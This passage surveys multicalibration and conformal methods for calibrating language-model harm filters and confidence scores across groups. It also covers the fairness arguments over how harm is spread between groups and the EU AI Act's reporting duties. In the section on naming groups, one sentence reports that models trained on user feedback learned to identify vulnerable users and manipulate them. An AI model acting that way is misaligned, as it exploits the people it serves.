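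Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, describe a simple version that checks only the groups. It starts with the ordinary split conformal threshold and finds the group with the largest squared coverage error, weighted by group size. It then recalculates the threshold for all queries in that group from the group's own calibration examples, and repeats until the errors stop improving. A query in two groups keeps the threshold from whichever group the method corrected last. Liu and Wu also test a quantile regression with a term for each group, similar to Gibbs and colleagues' method.

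*Fair Risk Control* (Zhang, Roth and Zhang, 2024) extends the approach to many other kinds of risk. The developer chooses a quantity whose average should be close to zero in every group, such as the prediction minus the outcome for calibration, or the coverage minus the target for conformal prediction. The algorithm finds a group whose average is too far from zero, adjusts the output slightly to bring it closer, and repeats.

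The proof that the adjustments stop generalizes the squared-error argument. It requires a function that is bounded below and whose slope is the chosen quantity. Each adjustment lowers the function by at least a fixed amount, so the number of adjustments is bounded, and the bound grows as 1/ε². The function is the squared error for calibration and the pinball loss for conformal thresholds.

The output can also be a long list of numbers, such as the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next word. Zhang and colleagues use this to reduce gender bias, such as a model continuing "He was a" with "doctor" more often than it does "She was a". Their bound again depends on the size of the group. If 5% of prompts contain female pronouns and the tolerance is 0.005, the probability of a profession after such a prompt can still differ from its overall probability by 10 percentage points.

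### Tests on language models

#### Biographies

Liu and Wu asked Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for biographies of 8,541 people who appear in the short answers to a set of Google search questions or in the accompanying Wikipedia articles. A language model split the biographies into claims and checked each claim. Liu and Wu formed 77 overlapping groups, each defined by one attribute, such as sex, or by a pair of attributes.

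They then predicted the probability that each claim was correct. One of their starting scores was self-consistency, the share of repeated biographies of the same person that also contained the claim. The table shows the typical gap, in percentage points, between predicted and observed accuracy for Llama with this score. Each figure is the square root of an average squared error that Liu and Wu report.

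| Method | All claims | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56.8 | 57.8 | 65.1 |
| Separate correction for each range of scores | 9.4 | 12.6 | 27.8 |
| The same, repeated by group | 1.9 | 5.4 | 12.2 |
| Logistic regression on the score | 1.5 | 8.0 | 24.1 |
| The same, with a term for each group | 1.2 | 3.3 | 7.9 |

Ordinary logistic regression made the predictions almost exactly right overall but left a 24-point gap in one group. Adding terms for the groups cut this to 8 points. The results were similar for Mistral and for two other starting scores. Some of the remaining gap in the worst of the 77 groups is probably chance, but all methods were tested on the same groups, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the consistent improvement.

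The best method is a logistic regression with a term for each group. When it fits its calibration data as well as possible, the average prediction in each group matches the observed rate, which is multiaccuracy. Multicalibration also requires a match at each predicted value, which the fit does not ensure. The iterative algorithm checks each value, but it has to estimate many more quantities from the same data, which may be why it did worse.

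Liu and Wu also tested the factuality filter, which deletes claims until the remaining ones are probably all true. The standard version was close to its coverage target overall, but its average error across groups was as high as about 10 points. The multivalid versions reduced these errors, though by less than in the test of individual claims. Liu and Wu suggest the reduction could be smaller because each biography counts as only one calibration example.

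#### Question answering and reasoning

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied the correction algorithm to question answering, grouping questions by topic. The method changes only the confidence score, not the language model. They found that the standard algorithm overfits easily, so they stopped it early and adapted the ranges to the data.

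Calibrating confidence by topic can still leave errors within a topic. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (October 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. After a correction by topic, answers about computer security with a stated confidence of 70% to 80% seemed well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the reasoning covered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the rest. These figures imply that about 39% of the answers were in the less accurate group.

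Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups based on the reasoning, such as whether the model expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, and used a language model to do the sorting. On four question-answering benchmarks, this lowered the mean squared error of the predictions by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topics alone. Groups based only on reasoning also improved calibration within topics. The additional groups also reduced error in a test of unsafe-response detection.

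The method only requires certain features of the written reasoning to correlate with errors. The reasoning need not be a true account of how the model reached its answer. An update to the model could change that correlation, and the developer would then have to recalibrate.

#### Differences between languages

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured the calibration of eight families of language models in over 100 languages. Models trained mainly for English, such as Llama 3, were well calibrated only in English. Aya, built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. For nearly all languages other than English, confidence estimates from a late but not final layer were better calibrated than those from the final layer. The study did not test multicalibration, but it shows that correcting calibration by language is likely to matter.

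#### Evidence that ordinary training is often enough

Training that minimizes squared error may produce a multicalibrated model without an extra step. Each multicalibration correction lowers squared error, so a model that no such correction could improve is already multicalibrated. Real training does not find a perfect minimum, so whether this happens in practice is an empirical question.

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. On five tabular datasets, such as income and credit records, the algorithms did not significantly improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be well calibrated within groups too.

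On text and images, the original algorithm improved results for the worst group in five of six cases. The table compares the algorithm on the two text cases with isotonic regression, an ordinary calibration method that ignores groups and adjusts all predictions using a single rising curve.

| Task and model | Worst group's calibration error, no correction | Multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
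|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Product reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

Multicalibration did worse than the ordinary method on toxic comments. It did much better on product reviews, but classification accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%. Hansen and colleagues also found that the algorithms often needed extensive tuning, and that holding back data for the correction could make the underlying model less accurate.

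These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and Wu, who found large errors within groups after ordinary calibration. A likely reason is that the models in Hansen's study were trained on labels for the task, whereas self-consistency is a general score that nobody had trained to predict whether claims about particular kinds of people are true. Most safety filters for language models could resemble either case, depending on how developers train their harm classifiers. Hansen and colleagues tested models with at most 90 million parameters, and the larger models in the other studies had 7 or 8 billion, so there is little evidence about frontier models.

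A developer can test whether a particular filter would benefit from multicalibration by first applying an ordinary calibration method, then comparing predicted and observed harm rates for each important group on new data. If the rates agree for a group, a multicalibration algorithm would add little for that group.

### How much data multicalibration needs

The original algorithm came with an upper bound on the number of labelled examples it needs, but the minimum needed by any algorithm remained unknown for years. In April 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* showed that this minimum grows as ε⁻³, apart from logarithmic factors, for collections of groups whose size may grow as the permitted error ε shrinks. By the paper's conversion, the original algorithm's bound grows as ε⁻⁷.

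Plain calibration needs only about 1/ε² examples, because predicting the overall harm rate for every query is enough. The proof for multicalibration rules out such shortcuts by constructing about 1/ε types of query, with harm rates that rise in small steps, and a collection of groups for which a predictor can be multicalibrated only if it is close to correct for nearly every type. Estimating one type's harm rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples, so estimating about 1/ε of them takes about 1/ε³.

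The number of groups has much less effect. Lu and colleagues give the full requirement as

log|G|/ε² + 1/ε³,

where |G| is the number of groups. At ε = 0.01, a million groups add only about 140,000 to the million examples from the second term.

The April result used a randomized predictor, which can give the same query a different predicted risk each time. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) showed that deterministic predictors can achieve the same ε⁻³ rate.

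Calibrated multiaccuracy requires fewer examples than multicalibration. Lu and colleagues proved in November 2026 that it needs about ε^(−5/2) examples with a randomized predictor, and about ε^(−8/3) times the cube root of log|G| with a deterministic one.

Predicting several linked quantities takes more examples. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that k quantities require about ε^(−(k+2)) examples. For calibrated estimates of CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases, a developer must also predict the quantile where those cases begin, so k is 2.

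| Property | Examples needed | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | ε⁻² | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized | ε^(−5/2) | 100,000 |
| Multicalibration | ε⁻³ | 1,000,000 |
| Multicalibration for a quantile and CVaR | ε⁻⁴ | 100,000,000 |

The figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. For a service with a 1% limit on harm, an error of 0.01 is as large as the limit. At ε = 0.001, multicalibration would need on the order of a billion examples, and plain calibration a million. These requirements are for the hardest cases, though. A harm rate near 1% takes fewer examples to estimate to within a given error than one near 50%, and real groups may be much simpler than those in the proof.

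If the number of groups is fixed, the number of examples required still grows only as ε⁻². Each query is either in or out of each group, so |G| groups divide the queries into at most 2^|G| combinations. A developer can estimate the harm rate in each combination separately, which takes up to about 2^|G|/ε² examples. At ε = 0.01, that is 80,000 examples for three groups and 1.28 million for seven. With seven groups, the general method may need fewer. Groups that don't overlap create far fewer combinations.

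### The difficulty of finding unknown groups

So far, the developer has had a list of groups short enough to check one at a time. To protect groups that nobody has thought of, the developer would need a much longer list. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 63 million groups defined by four features each, and a computer could check them all. If a group can depend on any number of the features, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ groups, too many to check one at a time.

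The obstacle is computation rather than data. The natural logarithm of 5 × 10⁴⁷ is only about 110, so the term log|G|/ε² comes to about 1.1 million examples at ε = 0.01. The data could be enough to show that the predictor mistreats some group, even though no practical search could find that group.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this search is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning. In that problem, a program receives labelled examples and a class of possible rules, but the labels need not follow any of the rules. If some rule in the class predicts the labels somewhat better than chance, the program must find a rule that also beats chance, though possibly by a smaller margin. The rule it finds may come from outside the class.

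A developer can label each example with the predictor's error, meaning the outcome minus the predicted risk. If the predictor underestimates harm in a group, membership in that group helps predict these labels. A program for weak agnostic learning would then find a rule that also helps predict them, and the developer could use that rule to correct the predictions.

Conversely, a multicalibrated predictor can solve the learning problem. If some rule predicts a set of labels better than chance, a multicalibrated predictor of those labels must give higher predictions, on average, where the rule predicts higher labels, so it can't be constant. Because it is also calibrated, its higher predictions go with higher labels, so it beats chance too. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) calls a weak agnostic learner both necessary and sufficient for multicalibration.

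Computer scientists believe weak agnostic learning is hard for many natural classes of rules. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time of the search must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

In practice, developers usually check only some of the possible groups. Large systems such as LinkedIn's define groups by available features or combinations of them, according to Hansen and colleagues, who used groups such as Black women, married people over 60 and reviews that mention books. Another approach is to train a second model, such as a set of small decision trees, to predict the first model's errors. The developer can then correct any errors it predicts, but if it predicts none, there may still be a mistreated group that this kind of model can't describe or failed to learn.

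### Accuracy and groups outside the collection

A multicalibrated predictor can be useless for telling harmful answers from harmless ones. If every group in the collection has a harm rate of 1%, a predictor that assigns 1% to every query is multicalibrated. A cut-off of 1% then releases every answer, and any stricter cut-off releases none.

However, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can make any predictor multicalibrated with almost no increase in squared error. If the correction changes the predictions substantially, it makes them more accurate. The loss of accuracy that Hansen and colleagues observed comes from limited data.

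Multicalibration provides no guarantee for groups outside the collection. In the traffic example, a predictor that assigned every conversation a 1% risk of failure would be calibrated overall. It would also be multicalibrated if the collection contained only topics, and both the rare language and the failures were spread evenly across them. Yet it would assign a 1% risk to conversations in the rare language, 60% of which failed.

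Adding the language to the collection would correct this only if the labels were right. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that their method addresses discrimination that arises during training, not unfairness in the data. If annotators miss half of the harmful answers in a language, a multicalibrated predictor will underestimate the risk by half.

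## What counts as fair protection

A developer who knew every group's harm rate exactly would still have to decide which rates to accept. One moral defense of the marginal guarantee is that it treats everyone alike, because everyone faces the same expected risk. If that is right, the stronger guarantees require more data and make the service less useful without making it fairer.

### The argument from equal expected risk

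Suppose people have to choose a safety filter before they know which language they speak or what they will ask. Each has a chance π_g of sending a query from group g, where the harm rate is r_g, so they all have the same expected risk, the population average Σ π_g · r_g. They would therefore all choose the filter with the lowest average, however unevenly its failures are distributed across groups.

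*Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) summarizes a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that supports this conclusion. If a society ranks policies by expected utility and prefers any policy that gives every person higher expected utility, it must rank policies by a weighted sum of individual expected utilities. If the weights are equal and every failure does equal damage, the best policy is the one with the fewest failures.

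A related argument comes from contractualism, the view that we must be able to justify our actions to each person they affect. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* describes a version for risky choices, in which the right action satisfies the strongest individual claim. Each person's claim depends on the expected value that a policy gives them beforehand. If everyone has the same good prospects, nobody has a strong claim against the policy, even though it is certain that some of them will suffer from it. The article rejects this version because contractualists would find some of its implications hard to accept.

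#### What people know about themselves

Real users know which language they speak. A speaker of the rare language in the traffic example faces a 60% risk per conversation, compared with the 1% average. If claims depend on what people know, this speaker has by far the strongest claim, and the ex ante view supports a guarantee for that language rather than an average one.

A defender of the average can reply that fairness requires people to ignore this knowledge, because otherwise the majority would choose whatever suits them. But people who ignored it might still care about more than the average. Many would accept a slightly higher risk in the common case to avoid a 0.5% chance of depending on a service that fails 60% of the time.

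Under the ex ante view, whether a policy is fair also depends on what people know about its failures. Suppose a developer knows that the filter fails badly in one language, but nobody knows which. Every user then has the same expected risk, so nobody has a special complaint. If an audit identified the language, its speakers would have one, even though the system's answers hadn't changed. The developer could therefore keep the policy defensible by never running the audit.

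Suikkanen objects in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that ex ante views give moral significance to irrelevant information about identity. Zameska disagrees in part, arguing in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that only actual people can provide reasons, so a standpoint that we know belongs to someone takes priority over one that may belong to nobody. On that view, two policies with the same expected loss can differ in how well we can justify them.

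In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue against always choosing the policy with the higher expected value for each person. Their example is a US panel's 2009 decision about mammograms, in which the option with somewhat higher expected value for everyone was substantially worse for those who ended up worst off. Applied to the unaudited filter, their title's advice is to protect the failing language now, before anyone knows which language it is, because a developer who knew would want to protect it whichever it was.

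#### Repeated risk

A bound on the harm rate per query allows the same number of failures whether they are spread randomly across users or concentrated on a few. The two cases are equally bad only if the fiftieth failure a user experiences does no more damage than the first.

Suppose everyone sends 50 queries and 1% of queries fail. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, as it might when each wrong answer about a treatment worsens the harm from the last, the expected damage is 0.745 units per person when failures fall at random. It is 25 units, about 34 times as much, when all the failures fall on the same 1% of users. Harsanyi's theorem can accommodate this difference because utility can reflect accumulated damage, but a bound on the average harm rate can't, since the rate is 1% in both cases.

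#### Gains to other people

In the traffic example, the average failure rate stays at 1% because there are fewer failures in the other languages, but that doesn't help speakers of the rare language.

The developer could compensate the users who are harmed. However, *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. If equal prospects already justified the policy to everyone, those who turned out unlucky would have no further claim.

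Actual consent to a policy may not help much either. Mongin (2016) argues that unanimous agreement has no normative standing when people agree for different reasons. Suppose one filter fails 1% of the time in each of two equally large groups, while another fails 0.1% of the time in one group and 3% in the other. If each group is 90% sure that it is the favored one, each expects the second filter to fail 0.39% of the time, and both choose it. The second filter actually fails 1.55% of the time on average, and the group with the 3% failure rate has agreed to it by mistake.

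#### The case for still counting the average

Some trade-offs between people are unavoidable. A service with a million conversations a day and one serious failure per 100,000 harms ten people daily. If each of them could veto the service because they would have been better off without it, nobody could offer it. The same reasoning would rule out driving and most medicine. Suikkanen accepts that views based only on outcomes give counterintuitive results in such cases.

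Suikkanen therefore proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, also combine final and expected well-being, for choices that affect who will exist. A mixed view fits safety filters well. The average matters because it determines the number of victims, and each group's rate matters because its members live with that risk. Equal expected risk is a good reason to want a low average, but it doesn't justify ignoring which users or topics the failures affect.

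### Four standards applied to two groups

If the distribution matters, a developer needs a standard for comparing distributions. Four common ones are:

- equal harm rates, so that r_g is the same in every group;
- a ceiling, so that r_g is at or below a fixed limit in every group;
- the lowest possible worst-group rate, so that the highest r_g is as low as the available options allow;
- a weighted average, in which harm to the worse-off group counts more than harm to others.

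Suppose group A sends 90% of queries and group B sends 10%. Human reviewers check doubtful answers, and moving reviewers from A to B lowers B's harm rate but raises A's. Settings 1 to 4 move progressively more reviewers to B. Setting 5 keeps the same split of reviewers as setting 3, but the developer loosens A's filter until the two harm rates match. The weighted average counts each harmful answer in group B three times, and the ceiling is 3%.

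| Setting | Harm rate, A | Harm rate, B | Average | Weighted average | Best by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 6.0% | 0.96% | 2.16% | Plain average |
| 2 | 0.7% | 3.8% | 1.01% | 1.77% | Weighted average |
| 3 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 1.38% | 1.98% | Ceiling, then lowest average |
| 4 | 1.8% | 2.5% | 1.87% | 2.37% | Worst-group rate |
| 5 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.00% | 3.60% | Equal rates |

Setting 5 is levelling down, which means reducing a difference by making the better-off group worse off. Compared with setting 3, it doesn't help group B, and a service with a million conversations a day has 16,200 more failures in group A. Setting 4 is better for both groups but fails the equality standard. Similarly, in the heart-attack screening, separate thresholds lowered coverage for people under 40 without helping anyone older.

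Equality still has advantages. If the majority suffers as many failures as everyone else, the developer has a stronger commercial reason to fix them. Differences also matter in themselves when people compete, such as when job applicants rely on the same chatbot. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey defend an egalitarian distribution over one that only gives priority to the worse off, for choices that affect who will exist.

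Exact equality is also hard to test. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated ten languages that all had the same 10% error rate. With 100 test cases per language, the best and worst measured rates differed by 9.2 percentage points on average, and with 400 cases by 4.6 points. Confidence intervals for the gap, built the usual way by resampling the data, never included the true value of zero. They recommend comparing the observed gap with the gap that chance alone would produce.

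A ceiling is easier to test, because the developer can check each group separately. It doesn't require levelling down but does allow it, since setting 5 also meets the 3% limit. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, and differences in harm below it don't count. A developer who needed to lower B's rate from 3.1% to 3.0% would have to accept almost any loss to A.

Minimizing the worst-group rate requires no fixed limit, but it ignores every other group. Moving from setting 3 to setting 4 prevents 500 failures a day in group B and causes 5,400 in group A, nearly 11 for each one prevented. The weighted average includes failures in both groups, but the best setting depends on how much weight harm to B gets relative to harm to A. Setting 1 is best for weights below 1.23, setting 2 for weights up to about 5.6, setting 3 up to 10.8, and setting 4 above that. No weight makes setting 5 the best.

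A developer can combine standards by ruling out settings above the ceiling and choosing among the rest by weighted average. In this example, this method selects setting 3 for any weight up to 10.8. It still guarantees each group minimum protection and gives the developer no reason to level down.

### The cost of protection to the protected group

The four standards compare only harm rates, but a filter usually lowers a group's harm rate by giving that group less. Examples include shorter biographies of obscure people, more deferrals for the oldest heart patients, and fewer answers under a tree of thresholds.

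Whether this is worthwhile depends on what people lose when they get no answer. Suppose a good answer brings a benefit b and a harmful one does damage h. Releasing an answer with a probability μ of harm is better than withholding it when

b(1 − μ) > hμ, or μ < b/(b + h).

If a harmful answer does 20 times as much damage as a good one does good, the service should release an answer when its risk of harm is below 4.8%. For people who have no doctor or library to turn to, a good answer might be worth twice as much, which would raise the limit to 9.1%. Under a limit that is right for the majority, the service could then withhold answers that these people would rather have. The limit would need to be lower for people to whom the same mistake does more damage, such as the highly vulnerable clients in the study of health and financial advice.

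#### Experiments with human decision-makers

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* reports randomized experiments on how equal coverage affects people who use prediction sets to make decisions. The 600 paid participants gave 30,000 answers in total. The tasks were to identify a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, an occupation from a written biography, and an emotion from a recording of speech. The researchers grouped the people in the photographs by age, and those in the biographies and recordings by gender.

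For each task, 50 participants worked without help. Three other groups of 50 saw prediction sets with a coverage target of 90%. One saw sets made with a common threshold, another saw sets made with a separate threshold for each demographic group, and the third saw sets made with a method that fixes the average number of labels per set. Each participant had 20 practice trials and 50 test trials.

Cresswell and colleagues measured the benefit to each demographic group by dividing the odds of a correct answer with prediction sets by the odds without them, after adjusting for difficulty. The last column of the table shows the largest benefit to any group divided by the smallest. A value of 1 means the sets helped every group equally.

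| Task and threshold | Gap in coverage (percentage points) | Gap in average set size (labels) | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, common | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs, separate | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, common | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies, separate | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Speech, common | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Speech, separate | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, separate thresholds made coverage more equal but the benefits less equal. To raise coverage for a group that the model classifies poorly, the method has to add labels to its sets, and a long list of possible answers helps people less than a short one. For photographs of older people, the odds ratio fell from 1.08 under the common threshold to 0.91 under separate ones, so participants did slightly worse than with no help. For photographs of younger people, which the model classified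 best, it rose from 1.34 to 1.37.

Several of the estimates for individual age groups, including the 0.91, are not statistically significant, so the evidence is mainly that the results agree across the three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set sizes instead of coverage, but their own data include an exception in which nearly equal set sizes did not make the benefits equal. For biographies, the method with a fixed average size gave women and men sets that differed by only 0.01 labels, yet the ratio of benefits was 1.34, as high as with separate thresholds.

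*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiments by replacing the participants with language models. It compared five conformal methods on the same three tasks and a fourth, predicting people's income brackets. On every task, benefits tended to be less equal under methods with more equal coverage and more equal under methods with more equal set sizes. On the income task, separate thresholds increased the average set size from 5.35 to 7.16 labels without increasing overall coverage.

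These trends are less certain than they look, because each rests on only five methods. The language models also reproduced the direction of the human results better than the size. In the speech task, for example, separate thresholds gave a ratio of 1.28 with people and 1.79 with a language model. Liu and colleagues present the approach as a cheap first test, not a replacement for human studies.

Their preferred method sets separate thresholds for clusters of similarly difficult labels, not for groups of people. It balanced helpful sets and equal benefits well, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for any demographic group. Whether to equalize coverage or set size depends on how people use the sets. If a doctor will consider only the diagnoses on a list, leaving out the right one could be fatal, so coverage matters most. If people use the list as a hint, a long one may be useless.

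Changing thresholds can move this burden between groups but often can't remove it. *FedCF* (2025) found that stricter limits on differences between groups made prediction sets larger on average. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) uses information theory to explain when large sets may be unavoidable because too much uncertainty about the answer remains, in which case the group needs a better model.

### Whom moderation systems protect and whom they silence

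A moderation system can fail the same community in two ways, by blocking its members' harmless speech and by missing abuse directed at them. Sabadin and colleagues measured both failures in October 2026 for five open systems in eleven languages. For each language, they used 882 to 973 harmless statements that resembled hate speech, such as replies that quoted an insult in order to reject it, and 138 to 145 hateful statements that contained no slurs or swear words.

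The table shows three of the systems: a list of offensive words and two models built to detect unsafe requests. In each cell, the first figure is the share of harmless statements the system flagged, and the second is the share of hateful ones it missed.

| Language | Word list | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% / 60.7% | 26.2% / 8.6% | 60.7% / 0.7% |
| German | 30.6% / 83.4% | 31.0% / 15.9% | 65.4% / 5.5% |
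| Arabic | 4.3% / 100% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 69.0% / 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0% / 100% | 19.9% / 77.1% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

All three systems had their lowest false-alarm rates in Hindi, but those rates alone would mislead an auditor about how well the systems served Hindi speakers. The word list contained Hindi only in its native script, so it never flagged anything in Hindi, and the two models missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. For Arabic, PolyGuard had both the highest rate of false alarms and the second-highest rate of missed hate.

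A different threshold would not fix this. Sabadin and colleagues also measured how often each system ranked a hateful statement above a harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. In nine of the languages, the average was 65% for the smallest Qwen3Guard model and 81% for the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%. A stricter threshold in Hindi would catch more hate but also block almost as much additional harmless speech. Native speakers' accuracy, averaged over hateful and harmless statements, was 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi.

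The larger model was therefore better on average but more unequal, and an average score would hide that inequality. The results are limited because the statements came from templates, with only about 20 per language for the hateful ones, and because the two guard models were built to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. All three researchers also work for or advise a company that develops moderation systems based on behavior instead of vocabulary, which gives them a commercial interest in the argument, although they tested none of the company's products.

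### Why filters can't equalize every kind of error

Even a filter that works well in every group can wrongly block one group's harmless queries more often than another's. Suppose that in each of two groups, 80% of the queries a filter blocks are harmful (a precision of 0.8), and the filter lets through 20% of harmful queries (a miss rate of 0.2). The groups differ only in the share of their queries that are harmful.

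| Per 10,000 queries | 10% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful queries blocked | 800 | 80 |
| Harmless queries blocked | 200 | 20 |
| All harmless queries | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Share of harmless queries blocked | 2.2% | 0.2% |

People with harmless queries in the first group are 11 times as likely to have them blocked, although they have done nothing to deserve it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship. If a share p of a group's queries is harmful, the filter blocks a share p(1 − miss rate) of all queries correctly. For each correct block, it makes (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing by the share of harmless queries, 1 − p, gives

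false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) · (1 − precision)/precision · (1 − miss rate).

If the two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different values of p, their false-alarm rates must differ. The developer could set both false-alarm rates to 2.2% while keeping the miss rate at 20%, but then the filter would block 220 harmless queries and 80 harmful ones in the second group, a precision of 27%.

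Chouldechova derived this to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. In data on 6,150 defendants from one Florida county, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates were equal, that difference alone would make the false-alarm rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants, so the two sides' findings could both be true.

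Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for predicted risks, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions: predictions are calibrated within each group, the average predicted risk for harmless cases is the same in both groups, and the average for harmful cases is also the same in both groups.

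Let x be the average prediction for harmless cases and y the average for harmful ones. Calibration means that the average prediction in a group equals p, its share of harmful cases, so

p = (1 − p)x + py, or x = (1 − y) · p/(1 − p).

If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy this equation in both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that all three conditions can hold approximately only if the groups have nearly equal shares of harmful cases or prediction is nearly perfect.

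A multicalibrated harm predictor meets the first condition, so it must fail at least one of the other two when harm rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect.

The conflict disappears when the groups have the same share of harmful cases or when prediction is perfect. Equal shares don't guarantee equal error rates, however. With equal shares, a predictor could meet all three conditions by assigning everyone the same risk, but it would be useless for filtering. A filter that only blocks or releases queries can avoid the conflict without perfect prediction. If everything it blocks is harmful, its false-alarm rate is zero in every group, even if it misses some harmful queries.

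When neither condition holds, the choice between equal precision and equal false-alarm rates depends on who is harmed. Equal precision means that a block is equally strong evidence against a user from either group, which matters if a block can lead to a suspended account. Equal false-alarm rates matter more if the main harm is that people can't get harmless answers.

The measured shares of harmful queries also depend on who labels the queries. Sabadin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators were less likely to label these tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect. Such biased labels raise the measured p, which makes a high false alarm rate look like the unavoidable result of a real difference.

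### Who names the groups

All these standards require someone, usually the developer, to choose the groups. A developer could group languages into broad categories, such as "African languages", meet the ceiling for each category, and never discover a failure in Somali. Narrower categories need more data. People in the affected communities are better placed to say which distinctions matter and which answers are harmful, though even they may disagree. In the moderation study, French annotators labeled 55% of the supposedly harmless statements as hateful.

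Developers also need to know who belongs to each group. Language is easy to identify because it is visible in the query, but vulnerability often isn't, since many people never mention a low income or a history of self-harm. A service that tries to infer such facts is guessing about sensitive parts of someone's private life.

Guesses about which users are vulnerable will often be wrong. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a detector identifies 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. Only about a quarter of the users it flags are vulnerable. The rest get a stricter filter and a false record of vulnerability, while a fifth of vulnerable users get no extra protection. Correct guesses are risky too, since the models trained on user feedback learned to identify vulnerable users and manipulate them.

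How much a developer needs to know about its users depends on the purpose. To measure harm rates, it needs information from only a sample of users, who can give it voluntarily. To apply separate thresholds, it must know which group each user who sends a query belongs to. A developer can avoid this by applying the vulnerable group's threshold to everyone, but it would then refuse more requests from people who don't need the protection. It could also let users choose a stricter setting, although those in crisis may be the least likely to do so.

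European law now makes it easier to collect sensitive data for measurement. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 4a, on finding and correcting bias, to the EU's AI Act. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as health data or ethnic origin, for this purpose. The new article extends the permission to organizations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, including ordinary chatbots.

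The conditions are strict. An organization may process the data only if doing so is necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would be inadequate. It must limit access to the data, not pass them to others, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026 to keep the requirement that such processing be strictly necessary. An audit fits these conditions better than a filter that needs data on each user's health every day. The article also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

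### What the EU AI Act requires developers to report

The AI Act contains a narrow duty to report performance by group. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must come with instructions that state its accuracy and known risks. "When appropriate", the instructions must also describe its performance for the specific people or groups on whom its provider intends it to be used. The instructions are for deployers, the organizations that use the system, and the article does not require the provider to publish them.

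Article 13 sets no maximum harm rate for any group and no limit on differences between groups. It doesn't specify which groups to report, how many examples to test or how to express uncertainty. A provider could comply by reporting a measured rate for each of several broad groups, without offering any of the statistical guarantees in this field. Article 13 also applies only to high-risk systems, which include those for certain uses in areas such as employment and education. Having millions of users does not by itself make a general-purpose chatbot high-risk.

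As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply, because the Digital Omnibus postponed it along with most other requirements for high-risk systems. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the first date covers the part of the Act containing Article 13.
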